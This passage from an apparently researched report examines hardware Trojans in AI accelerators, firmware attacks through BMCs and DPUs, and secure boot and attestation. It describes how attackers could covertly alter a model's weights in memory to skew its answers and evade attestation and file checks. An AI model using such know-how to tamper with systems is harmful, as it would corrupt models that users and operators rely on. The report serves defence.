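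The second method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, so those misses came from the first method and not from the quality of the images. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre one, where the software misidentified bright spots as vias. Because the two methods fail in different ways, it makes sense to use both.

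However, the planted changes were random, and a real attacker could choose ones that are harder to see. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different things but have identical via patterns. Four pairs each consist of an inverter and a buffer, and the fifth consists of an XOR and an XNOR gate. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish the cells in a pair, because their vias are in the same places. The cell-swap attack on the Ibex processor relies on pairs like these.

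A simple remedy is for the designer to tell the layout software never to use the nine types of cell that make up the five pairs. An attacker could still put one of them into the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. When Dorschel and colleagues applied this rule to their 28-nanometre Ibex layout, the area grew by 0.013%, power use by 0.022% and delays by 0.047%. With increases this small, there is little reason not to apply the rule. Foundries could go further and give every type of cell its own via pattern.

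This would not stop an attacker who changes the doping, since that leaves every via in place. Some electron microscopy methods can show differences in doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of doping across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

### What follows for 3 nanometres

No known public study does the same for a 3-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect more cells to look alike as processes shrink. On their scale, where 1 means identical, two different cells of the same width scored about 0.35 to 0.37 on average in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The prediction relies heavily on a single 28-nanometre library, but it is plausible because newer processes require more regular patterns. If many more cells looked alike at 3 nanometres, avoiding lookalikes would also cost more.

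The size of an accelerator is a more certain problem. At 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to scan a die of 800 square millimetres. If a 3-nanometre chip needed pixels a third as wide, it would need nine times as many, and the scan would take about 31 years. Thirty microscopes could finish in about a year, and industrial machines that scan with many beams at once are much faster than the microscope in this study. A government or a company like NVIDIA could probably afford this, but an ordinary buyer couldn't.

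The false alarms would be easier to manage. If the die had 5 billion cells and produced false alarms at the same rate as the 28-nanometre chip, which had 91, inspectors would have to check about 310,000 pictures. At ten seconds each, that would take roughly 860 hours.

Inspectors could save most of the imaging time by imaging only the circuits an attacker is most likely to target, such as privilege checks, key storage and random-number generators. If these took up 1% of the die, one microscope could cover them in about four months. Inspectors would miss a payload elsewhere on the die, which could still corrupt calculations.

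Such an inspection requires the layout file. NVIDIA has the layouts of its GPUs, but its customers don't, so an AI company would have to rely on NVIDIA or on an inspector that NVIDIA trusted. Future processes may also need new methods. On TSMC's A16, for example, inspectors would have to remove the power wiring on the back to see the cells from that side.

### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays pass through a chip, so a computer can combine pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image while the chip's layers stay in place. In 2024 a team working at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The previous limit was about 15 nanometres, too coarse to show the transistors in modern chips. EPFL's *X-ray world record* describes how shorter exposures and better software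 made the finer resolution possible.

Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that a brighter beam could in theory cut this to one. At the team's rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second, 40 hours is enough to image a cube only about 5 micrometres on each side. A large accelerator die would need about 32 million such cubes, which would take more than 3,600 years even at an hour each. The method can check a suspicious spot, but someone has to know where to look and cut out the piece.

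Laboratory X-ray machines are far less precise. Commercial ones typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), which describes an experimental machine that can show features of 160 nanometres. Much finer resolution is very hard to reach because the number of X-ray photons needed rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, according to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. To get from 160 to 10 nanometres, a machine would need 16⁴, or about 65,000, times as many photons for the same volume. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a tabletop instrument that is meant to work without a particle accelerator, but preparing the chip for imaging stops it from working.

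Infrared imaging is a cheaper and gentler way to inspect a chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits from behind, even inside a finished product. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a method that shows features of about a micrometre. That is enough to find a large block of extra circuitry, and the chip's self-tests can then check the smaller details. Pressing a silicon lens against the chip gives sharper pictures, but because the light's wavelength is at least 1 micrometre, the resolution limit is still roughly 150 to 200 nanometres, about the height of a logic cell made with a 3-nanometre process.

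For an accelerator, infrared imaging may be most useful for checking the package. Inspectors could remove the cooler and lid and look for an extra or substituted die, and the accelerator would probably still work afterwards.

### How many chips to examine

If a share f of the chips is altered and inspectors examine n of them perfectly, chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

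1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one among 100 | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If a chip is made from a single set of masks, altering that set alters every chip, so one perfect inspection would reveal the change. A popular product may use several copies of the set. If an attacker altered one copy out of five, inspectors would need to examine 14 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. They must also choose the chips themselves, because a dishonest foundry could hand over clean ones.

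Examining 3,000 chips is not feasible for a large accelerator because each one could take years of microscope time, although the unpackaged dies would cost only about $2 million at $700 each. Sampling is therefore a good defence against an attack on the whole product but a poor one against an attack on a few selected chips. However, altering only a few chips is harder for a foundry because it would need separate masks or special processing for some wafers.

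Real inspections are not perfect. If inspectors notice the change in an altered chip with probability d, and their misses are independent, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Suppose every chip is altered, but dust and noise hide the change half the time, so d is 0.5. Inspecting five chips then gives a 97% chance of detecting the change. If the method cannot see the change, d is 0, and inspecting more chips does not help.

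### Protecting the file and splitting production

The cheapest way to prevent tampering is to protect the layout file. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers and foundries authenticate each file, limit who can open it and keep a record of every change. These measures would stop an outsider who intercepts the file and hinder a single dishonest employee, but they would not stop an attack by the foundry's management.

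Split manufacturing tries to deal with that case by never giving one foundry the whole design. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second foundry that the designer trusts adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees many cells but not all the connections between them, so it should struggle to find the right place for a Trojan.

In practice the foundry can guess many of the connections, because layout software puts connected cells close together. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed that an attacker could use this to work out 96% of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits. Designers can mislead the attacker by moving cells or wires around, but this makes the chip larger or slower.

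The method is poorly suited to leading-edge accelerators. The second, trusted foundry would have to align its wiring with another company's 3-nanometre wafers, and the two companies would have to agree on who pays for wafers that fail. The trusted foundry would also become another bottleneck. A designer could instead hide some connections in the interposer, which a packager can make separately from the dies. But this would hide very little of what an attacker needs, because each large compute die in a GPU contains complete processors.

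### Locking the logic and filling the gaps

Logic locking keeps the foundry from knowing exactly what a chip does, even though the foundry gets the whole layout. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key. For example, an XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. After manufacture, someone the designer trusts loads the right key, without which the chip doesn't work properly.

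Attackers have become good at working out the keys. In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published a method that defeated most locking schemes of the time. It compares the locked design with a working chip and rules out wrong keys until only correct ones remain. Other attacks need only the layout. MuxLink trains a neural network on how a design's ordinary gates connect, then uses it to predict how the locked parts should connect.

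Wang and colleagues designed TroLLoc to resist such predictions. When they tested MuxLink on an older locking scheme, it correctly predicted 69% to 98% of the key bits it attempted, depending on the circuit. On TroLLoc it predicted 45% to 70% correctly, and on most circuits its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers assumed that the attacker had no working chip to study. This is reasonable for the first wafers, but an accelerator stays in production for a year or more, so a foundry could buy one, use it to recover the key and then alter later wafers.

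TroLLoc also fills empty space on the chip, because a Trojan made of extra cells needs that space. Ordinary filler offers little protection, since an attacker can remove it without affecting the chip, so TroLLoc uses locked gates that belong to the working circuit. On 12 small designs for a 45-nanometre process, it left only 1% to 6% of the cell area empty. When Wang and colleagues tried to insert nine Trojans, the better of their two versions of TroLLoc made eight of the attempts harder and six of them impractical.

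The added circuits raised power use by about 18% on average, which would be a large increase in a data centre. The increase ranged from about 1% to 45%, and was lowest, at 1% to 5%, in the designs that were already fairly full. Accelerator designers pack their chips tightly to save money, so the increase in their chips might be near the lower end, but they would also have less room to add locked gates.

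Skilled attackers can find space even in a tightly packed design. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues) describes a contest on simulated 7-nanometre layouts of six encryption circuits. Four teams, with 23 designers in all, spent about 3,200 hours hardening the layouts. They shrank the chips, filled gaps with working components and moved cells to break up the remaining empty areas, but even the best layouts kept some weaknesses. Three attackers, who spent about 1,100 hours, removed unnecessary components to make room and then inserted Trojans with the tools that engineers use for late design changes.

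The contest is the most relevant evidence for modern chips, but it favoured the attackers because the organisers told them which parts of each circuit held secrets. Attackers would have to work this out for themselves on a real GPU. The contest also favoured the defenders, because its largest circuit had only about 264,000 cells. An accelerator has thousands of times as many, and therefore many more places to hide a Trojan. Yang and colleagues' analogue trigger may need as few as 20 of the small slots into which designers place cells.

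Filling the gaps in a chip's layout does not stop an attacker who swaps cells or changes the doping, because neither change needs extra room. Logic locking can still help by hiding what each cell does. For a leading-edge accelerator, it would be more sensible to lock and fill only the small control processors and key storage than the whole die.

### Checking results on other chips

An AI company can also accept that a chip may be altered and check its results by running the same calculation on an accelerator from a different maker. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, and a third chip can show which result to trust. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make two different designs produce the same wrong result at the same time. Two GPUs of the same model offer much less protection, since both could contain the same Trojan.

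Repeating everything would at least double the computing bill, but the company could repeat a random share q of its calculations. If a Trojan corrupts m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If the company repeated 1% of the work, it would have a 95% chance of noticing a Trojan that corrupted 300 calculations, but only a 1% chance if it corrupted one. This takes little extra computing and protects against the sort of ageing attack that slowly makes a whole fleet unreliable. Large data-centre operators already test for chips that give wrong answers because of ordinary defects, and they could probably extend those tests.

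Comparing results from two makers' chips is difficult because accelerators round their results and different designs add numbers in a different order, so two unaltered chips often produce slightly different results. The check has to allow for small differences, and an attacker could keep the errors they introduce small enough to pass. The software also has to run on both makers' chips, which can take a lot of engineering.

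Chips from different makers aren't fully independent, because most makers use TSMC and two designers may have bought the same circuit block. A shared foundry matters less here than a shared block, because someone at TSMC would have to alter two very different designs so that their errors matched. Comparing answers also can't reveal a Trojan that leaks keys or lets an intruder take control if the chip's calculations stay correct.

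## The case that firmware is the easier target

Someone who wants control of an AI server may not need to alter its hardware. Most of the server's larger chips run firmware, which people can rewrite long after the chips leave the factory. Eclypsium, an American company that checks firmware for its customers, argues in *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) that an attacker who controls the BMC or the accelerator's firmware may be able to bypass the security software that runs above it.

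Firmware-security researchers first argue that firmware is cheaper to alter than hardware. An attacker needs only a few skilled programmers and a copy of the device to practise on, rather than masks and months of production. Finding weaknesses is also getting easier. AI models from Google and Anthropic independently found an 18-year-old critical flaw in UEFI, the main processor's start-up firmware, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Such searches also help defenders, but only once owners install the fixes.

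An attacker also has more chances to tamper with firmware than to insert a hardware Trojan, because the company that writes the firmware, the factory that loads it, the shipper, the installer and every later administrator may be able to change it.

The attacker can also choose how many customers to affect. An NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack has 18 compute trays, each in effect a server with its own BMC. At the December rate, an altered BMC file loaded at the factory would reach about 18,000 trays a month. The same file loaded onto one tray during shipping would reach one customer. A foundry that alters a mask can't single out a customer this way.

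Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove altered firmware, because the operating system is on the server's drives, while most firmware is in separate memory chips on the circuit boards. To remove it, the owner has to rewrite those chips, and the altered firmware can obstruct this, for example by reporting that an update succeeded when it never took place.

### The firmware in one AI server

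A Vera Rubin tray has four GPUs and two main processors, plus network cards, drives, a BMC and the controllers for power and cooling. The table covers AI servers in general, and the suppliers it lists are examples.

| Component | Who writes the firmware | Who can normally update it | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | NVIDIA | The server's owner, using files signed by NVIDIA | Weights, prompts and outputs in the GPU's memory |
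| BMC | AMI, or the server maker using the open-source OpenBMC | The owner, usually over a separate management network | Start-up settings and, through them, the operating system and everything it runs |
| Main processor (UEFI) | AMI, Insyde or the server maker, with code from the processor's designer | The owner, through the operating system or the BMC | The operating system as it starts, then the host's memory |
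| Network card or DPU | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD or Intel | The owner or cloud operator | Data on the network; host memory too, unless something blocks access |
| Storage drive | The drive's maker, such as Samsung or Micron | The owner, using the maker's files | Stored weights and training data that nobody has encrypted |
| Power supply and voltage regulators | Makers such as Delta and Infineon | The server maker, sometimes the owner through the BMC | No data; shutdowns, calculation errors or physical damage |
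| Cooling | Makers such as Vertiv, or the server maker | The data centre's operator or the maker's technicians | No data; slower chips or shutdowns |

The most valuable targets are the components that can reach a model's weights, which the research organisation RAND describes as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. The GPU's firmware is closest to the weights, but it is probably also the hardest for an outsider to change, because NVIDIA writes it and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature. Part of this firmware isn't stored on the GPU. The driver loads that part each time the machine starts, so replacing the driver replaces it too.

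The BMC doesn't normally handle a model's data, but it can act as the server's keyboard and screen, restart the machine and install a different operating system. It also has its own network connection, often running at 1 gigabit per second. Stealing 1 terabyte of weights at that speed would take about 2.2 hours, and that much traffic on a management network ought to attract attention.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA presents its BlueField DPU as a security product that keeps monitoring and access rules separate from the host, the main computer it serves. That separation protects the DPU's software if an attacker takes over the host, but security software on the host has little chance of noticing an attacker who takes over the DPU.

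Network cards and DPUs can also use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory without going through the main processor. A circuit called an IOMMU can restrict each device to certain parts of memory if the operator has turned it on and configured it properly.

Altered storage firmware can change the data on a drive. In 2013 Jonas Zaddach and colleagues rewrote the firmware of an ordinary hard drive so that it replaced chosen data as the computer saved it, and the drive lost less than 1% of its speed. An AI company can guard against this fairly easily by encrypting its weights before storing them and verifying a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, when it loads them.

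Tampering with power and cooling controllers mainly threatens availability. In 2023 Zitai Chen and David Oswald showed that an attacker with administrator access to a Supermicro server could use its voltage controls to destroy the main processor. An attacker who did this across a data centre would leave the owner waiting for replacements that TSMC has little spare capacity to make.

### What NVIDIA found in BMC firmware

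The best public evidence about BMCs comes from NVIDIA, which uses them in its own servers. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team examined a BMC firmware package by AMI, an American company whose code runs in many brands of server. The team had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote programs that successfully exploited nine of them.

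Some weaknesses involved passwords. The firmware revealed information that helped attackers guess them, and it stored encryption keys next to the passwords they protected. Other weaknesses gave anyone who had logged in far more access to the BMC's memory and files than an administrator needs. The most serious were memory errors that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Memory errors were much easier to exploit because the firmware lacked several protections that have been standard in ordinary operating systems for years.

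NVIDIA's team used the BMC to take control of the host's operating system without an account on it. In a separate test, the team changed the host's stored start-up settings and turned off secure boot. It did not alter a model, but anyone who controls the operating system can usually read or change a model running on it. These findings support an earlier warning in Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* that a BMC backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers could be used to control models, their training data and their results.

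NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate faults in firmware that its own customers use, and AMI has since patched them. The attacks require a connection to the BMC. NVIDIA advises owners to put BMCs on an isolated network and never expose them to the internet, which makes attacks from outside much harder. This advice helps less against someone who works in the data centre or who had access to the server before it was delivered.

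Attackers have already used a flaw of this kind. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, which let an attacker skip the login in AMI's BMC firmware and take full control. It scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. AMI released a fix that month, but each server maker then had to add it to its own version of the firmware, and each owner had to install the update.

In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing is good evidence that people attack BMCs, but CISA did not name the attackers or the victims, so the listing doesn't show that anyone has attacked an AI server this way.

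### Changing a model's answers

Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael showed at the CanSecWest security conference in 2026 that attackers can also get in through a DPU. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* describes how they bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, installed what they call the first known DPU bootkit (malicious code that runs before the operating system), and then used the DPU to attack the host's memory.

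In October 2026 Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated what an attacker with access to a server's DPU or BMC could do to an AI model. The attacker also needed technical knowledge, and certain protections had to be off, according to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*. An attacker who controlled the DPU could read and change code and data in the server's memory.

The researchers changed the model's weights remotely. In one test, this considerably raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate medical help. The attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing, according to 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

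An attacker could plausibly change one answer and leave most others alone. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a single layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with little effect on unrelated answers. Cruder changes can wreck a model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes a GPU memory attack that needed no supply-chain access, in which one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A targeted change is more dangerous because the model would still appear to work, so nobody would take it out of service.

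*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the Eclypsium report's warning that a small change could make a model write code with weak security checks or choose unsafe software packages. A developer who trusted such a model could build these weaknesses into other systems, where they would remain even after somebody repaired the server.

Many companies check a model's weights when they load them. But according to International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), an attacker can change the copy in memory afterwards, which the report it covers calls an "integrity gap". The file on the drive stays correct, so checking it again would not reveal the change. Attestation, a device's signed report of the firmware it is running, might not help either, because NVIDIA says it typically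 happens only once, at start-up.

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, an Eclypsium announcement (Garland, 2026), says that traditional security controls could miss such a compromise. This claim is general, but it makes sense for tools that watch programs and files on the host, since a DPU can change memory without starting a program or opening a file there.

A company could check the weights in memory more often. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read about 22 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes roughly 13 milliseconds. Even if computing a checksum took a hundred times as long, an hourly check would use less than 0.04% of the GPU's time. But it is hard to find a safe place to run the check, because an attacker who controls the host could alter the checking program or its result.

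**How far to trust the demonstration.** Eclypsium sells protection against these attacks and has commercial ties to NVIDIA. In December 2025 it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA also sells security products, and it announced a new safety platform for AI agents at about the time of the demonstration. However, the demonstration shows one of NVIDIA's own platforms being misused, which seems unlikely to help NVIDIA sell it.

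CNN asked two independent hardware-security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible, Kalaycı reports. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route, according to 何. Eclypsium answers that protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. The two companies don't really contradict each other. The practical risk depends on how many AI servers run with those protections off, and neither company's statement gives that number.

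The researchers started with access to the DPU or BMC, so the demonstration does not show how hard it is to get that access at a well-defended AI company. It also does not show that the attack works on a server with the relevant protections turned on. The report warns that China, Russia or the United States could target particular users, but the two tests changed a model's answers to particular questions and did not target particular users.

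Targeting a user of a large public service would be harder. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 copies of a model and sends each question to one at random. An attacker who has altered one copy affects 0.1% of the answers. A user who asks 20 questions has about a 2% chance of reaching the altered copy. The attacker would need to alter many more servers or find a way to control where that user's questions go. A customer with its own dedicated servers, such as an intelligence agency, would be much easier to target.

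### When a later attack becomes a supply-chain attack

Most of this evidence concerns attacks on servers already in use. CVE-2024-54085 was an accidental flaw in AMI's code that attackers exploited after delivery. In supply-chain tampering, somebody changes the firmware before the customer receives it, perhaps at AMI, at the server factory or in a warehouse. A customer can reduce later attacks by installing fixes and isolating the BMC, but neither step deals with a malicious change already present at delivery.

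The evidence is still relevant to supply-chain tampering because an altered BMC gives an attacker the same control however it was altered. It shows what a tamperer could gain, but it is much weaker evidence of how often anyone tampers with new servers.

Servers also change hands, which makes the distinction between attacks before and after delivery less clear. If one user alters the firmware and another then receives the machine, the attack happened after delivery to the first user but before delivery to the second.

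In research published in 2019, Eclypsium tested this by renting a whole physical server from IBM's cloud. It made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. When it rented the same server again, IBM had removed the extra account but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware on every server before passing the server to another customer.

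This risk applies mainly to companies that rent out whole machines, since customers who rent only a virtual machine normally can't reach the firmware. An AI company that rents GPUs for a few months may be the third or fourth user of the same server. It has to rely on the cloud operator to rewrite the BMC, UEFI, network card and drive firmware between customers.

Repairs create a similar problem on a larger scale. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days, and faulty GPU memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each fault meant replacing one GPU, the replacement rate would be about 9% a year, or 9,000 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000. Some replacements are refurbished parts that have been in another customer's machine and then a repair centre, and somebody could have changed the firmware at either place.

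Resale has the weakest controls. Buyers of used servers often know little about the previous owner. In 2023 the security company ESET examined 16 second-hand network routers and found sensitive company data on nine. If sellers don't always erase their own data, they are unlikely to check every firmware chip for the buyer. More accelerators will probably reach the second-hand market as large companies replace older generations.

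A trusted factory can't prevent these firmware changes, because they happen after the machine leaves. Buyers would need to know a part's whole history or rewrite its firmware themselves.

### Why not use an easier route?

An attacker who can reach a BMC or DPU can often reach other targets too. Geller calls the host machine the easiest target, because it runs an operating system, graphics drivers and other software that an attacker can exploit. Someone with an administrator's password may be able to copy the weights or replace the stored model without firmware skills. For a quick theft or a single act of sabotage, the host is easier to attack than the firmware.

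The case for attacking firmware is stronger when the attacker wants to stay for a long time. Suppose an owner reinstalls the operating system every month, and an attacker who relies on the operating system has a 90% chance of getting back in each time. The chance of getting back in all 12 times in a year is 0.9¹², or 28%. An attacker in the firmware doesn't have to break in again until the owner rewrites the firmware or replaces the affected chip, which many owners do only when an update comes out. Such an attacker can also change a model's weights in memory, which leaves no altered file for the owner to find.

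Hiding in firmware is difficult, though. Firmware differs between server models, so an attacker may have to adapt the code for each one, and a mistake can stop a machine from starting and draw attention. Devices may also reject code without a valid signature. The effort would seldom be worthwhile for a criminal looking for money, but it might be for an intelligence service that wanted years of access to one AI laboratory.

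The objection is weakest when the attacker handles the server before delivery. At that point the machine holds none of the customer's passwords or weights, and the customer will probably erase any operating system already on it. Altered firmware would survive the erasure. The attacker could add a component to the circuit board instead, but this takes more work and leaves something an inspector can see.

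## Whether signed firmware and attestation can be relied on

Makers of servers and accelerators defend against altered firmware mainly with digital signatures. The firmware's author signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since. Many chips run only code that passes this check, and some can also prove to their owner which firmware they are running. Both defences should work well against someone who swaps firmware in a warehouse or repair centre, but researchers broke several versions of them in 2025 and 2026.

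### How secure boot works

A chip makes its first check using its root of trust, which consists of start-up code in read-only memory and a public key that the maker fixes in the hardware. To save space, the maker usually stores only a hash of the key, a short number that is practically impossible to produce from a different key. The hash is stored in fuses, tiny links that the factory can burn once and nobody can normally restore.

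When the chip powers on:

1. The read-only code loads the first piece of firmware and the public key that came with it.
2. It computes the key's hash and compares it with the fuses.
3. It uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.
4. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the sequence of firmware checks for NVIDIA's H100. On some boards, a separate controller first checks the firmware of a small security processor inside the GPU. The security processor's own read-only code then checks it again. Next, the security processor checks the driver-supplied code that starts the GPU's main control processor.

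A signature shows who approved a piece of code, but approved code can contain mistakes that let an attacker take it over while it runs. The claim in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) that these mechanisms ensure the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware" is therefore a little too strong.

Old firmware is a particular problem because its signature stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in it. An attacker could install the old version and then use the flaw. To prevent this, a maker can give each release a security number and burn another fuse whenever it retires a flawed version. The chip then runs a release only if

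security number ≥ number of burned fuses

A chip with three fuses burned won't start firmware release 2, so the owner can't go back to that release even if the new one causes trouble. NVIDIA has a similar restriction for its confidential-computing GPUs and doesn't support a return to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier once version 1.8.0 is installed, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*.

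### Giving each chip an identity

Secure boot uses the same NVIDIA public key on every GPU of a model, so it can't distinguish one GPU from another. To identify individual GPUs, the factory burns a unique identity key into each H100, where only one security processor can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, which it computes at start-up:

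attestation key = f(fused secret, hash of the firmware)

Here f is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the key to the secret. Different firmware produces a different key, so replacement firmware can't sign reports with the original's key.

A chip can also derive a key from its own physical variations. When SRAM, a common type of memory, powers up, tiny differences between transistors push each cell towards 0 or 1, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Engineers call such a circuit a physically unclonable function. The pattern varies slightly from one start to the next. If each cell has a 5% chance of reading wrong, 256 cells would give the correct 256-bit key only about twice in a million starts. If each bit were instead set by the majority of 15 cells, the key would be wrong about once in 20,000 starts.

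A key derived from a physically unclonable function doesn't exist while the power is off, so nobody can read it from the fuses under a microscope. But "unclonable" is an exaggeration, because in 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues used an ion beam to copy one chip's SRAM pattern onto another. Somebody also has to record, in a factory they trust, which public key belongs to which genuine chip.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a form of attestation for people who rent GPUs. The method identifies a GPU by small differences in memory timing and needs no vendor key. It could help a customer check that they still have the same GPU as last week, but it can't show which firmware the GPU is running.

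### A buyer checks a new GPU

Suppose a company has just received a server with an NVIDIA GPU and wants to know whether the GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered. It can use attestation, in which the device signs a report about itself. Gu and colleagues and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The buyer starts a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server whose memory the main processor encrypts. The checking program runs there because an attacker who controlled the ordinary operating system could falsify the result.
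2. The program collects a chain of five certificates, in which each one vouches for the next. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. Somebody may have altered the driver, so the program replaces NVIDIA's top certificate with its own copy.
3. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It sends the GPU a fresh random number, called a challenge. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number, its firmware and driver versions, and 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. An attacker can't replay an old report because it would contain a different number.
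5. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct measurements for those versions and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the buyer can allow the GPU to start work.

A correct answer to an attestation challenge is strong evidence that somebody holding a key certified by NVIDIA has just signed the report, and that the reported firmware is a version NVIDIA published. The check should catch a counterfeit GPU that lacks a valid key, or a genuine one whose firmware somebody replaced during shipping.

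GPU attestation doesn't rule out a hardware Trojan, because the GPU measures its firmware but can't measure its own transistors. It also doesn't cover the BMC, the drives or the network cards, which need separate checks. An attacker who controls one of those might still change the model's weights in memory after attestation.

The attestation report doesn't establish where the GPU is. An attacker could pass the buyer's challenge to a genuine GPU in another building and send back its answer. The buyer can make this harder by comparing the identity in the certificate with a list from NVIDIA of the GPUs in its order. The buyer should also send work only over an encrypted connection to the GPU that answered.

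### Current designs and who uses them

The driver and the GPU set up their encrypted connection using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF. SPDM defines how one component requests another's certificates and measurements, and how the two agree on encryption keys. The device's maker decides what to measure and which values are correct. NVIDIA also uses SPDM to attest other devices (NVIDIA, 2025), so a buyer can check a network card in much the same way as a GPU.

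Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into their chips. Microsoft founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. According to the Open Compute Project, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said at the launch that low-level hardware security needed more transparency and consistency. Anyone can inspect the circuit design, and chipmakers are supposed to use it without changes. The second version is also meant for drives, BMCs, memory modules and power supplies, so it is relevant to much of the firmware in an AI server.

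The CHIPS Alliance, which manages Caliptra, leaves some of the hardest steps out of its specification, including the foundry's work of fitting the circuit into a chip, physical protection of the layout, and testing and set-up after manufacture. A buyer can use the open design to check what the root of trust should do, but not whether the foundry built it as designed.

NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, recommend that makers protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen, and restore a clean version. Secure boot and signed updates protect the firmware, and measurements of it help detect changes. Recovery needs a clean copy and a way to install it that altered firmware can't block. Caliptra 2.1 helps with recovery by letting a chip receive its firmware from elsewhere at start-up, a feature the CHIPS Alliance calls streaming boot.

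Attestation is best documented for NVIDIA's accelerators. NVIDIA lists the H100, H200, H20, H800 and B200 as supporting confidential computing, which includes attestation. The server also needs an Intel or AMD processor with suitable security features. The process for a single GPU is the same on Blackwell as on the older Hopper generation, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. In January 2026 NVIDIA said that Vera Rubin would extend confidential computing to a whole rack. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, the older A100 had only a proof of concept. Google says its Private AI Compute service uses attestation with its TPUs.

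Nobody seems to have published a count of how many operators check these reports, but there are signs that few do. The Cybersecurity News checklist, which promotes Eclypsium's products, advises operators to start attestation pilots in their first 30 days. Osborne writes that companies' AI security has focused for years on the application layer.

Even a few careful customers could deter an attacker who alters a whole product line. If 5% of customers check their firmware and the altered version reaches 50 customers, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

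### Signature checks and attestation that failed

Three published results test these defences in different places.

| Weakness | Access needed | Products affected | Does fixing it take new hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty signature check (2025) | Administrator rights on the BMC | Some Supermicro server boards | No; updates fixed it |
| Exposed memory traffic (2025) | Physical access to the server's memory | Intel and AMD server processors, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation indirectly | Yes |
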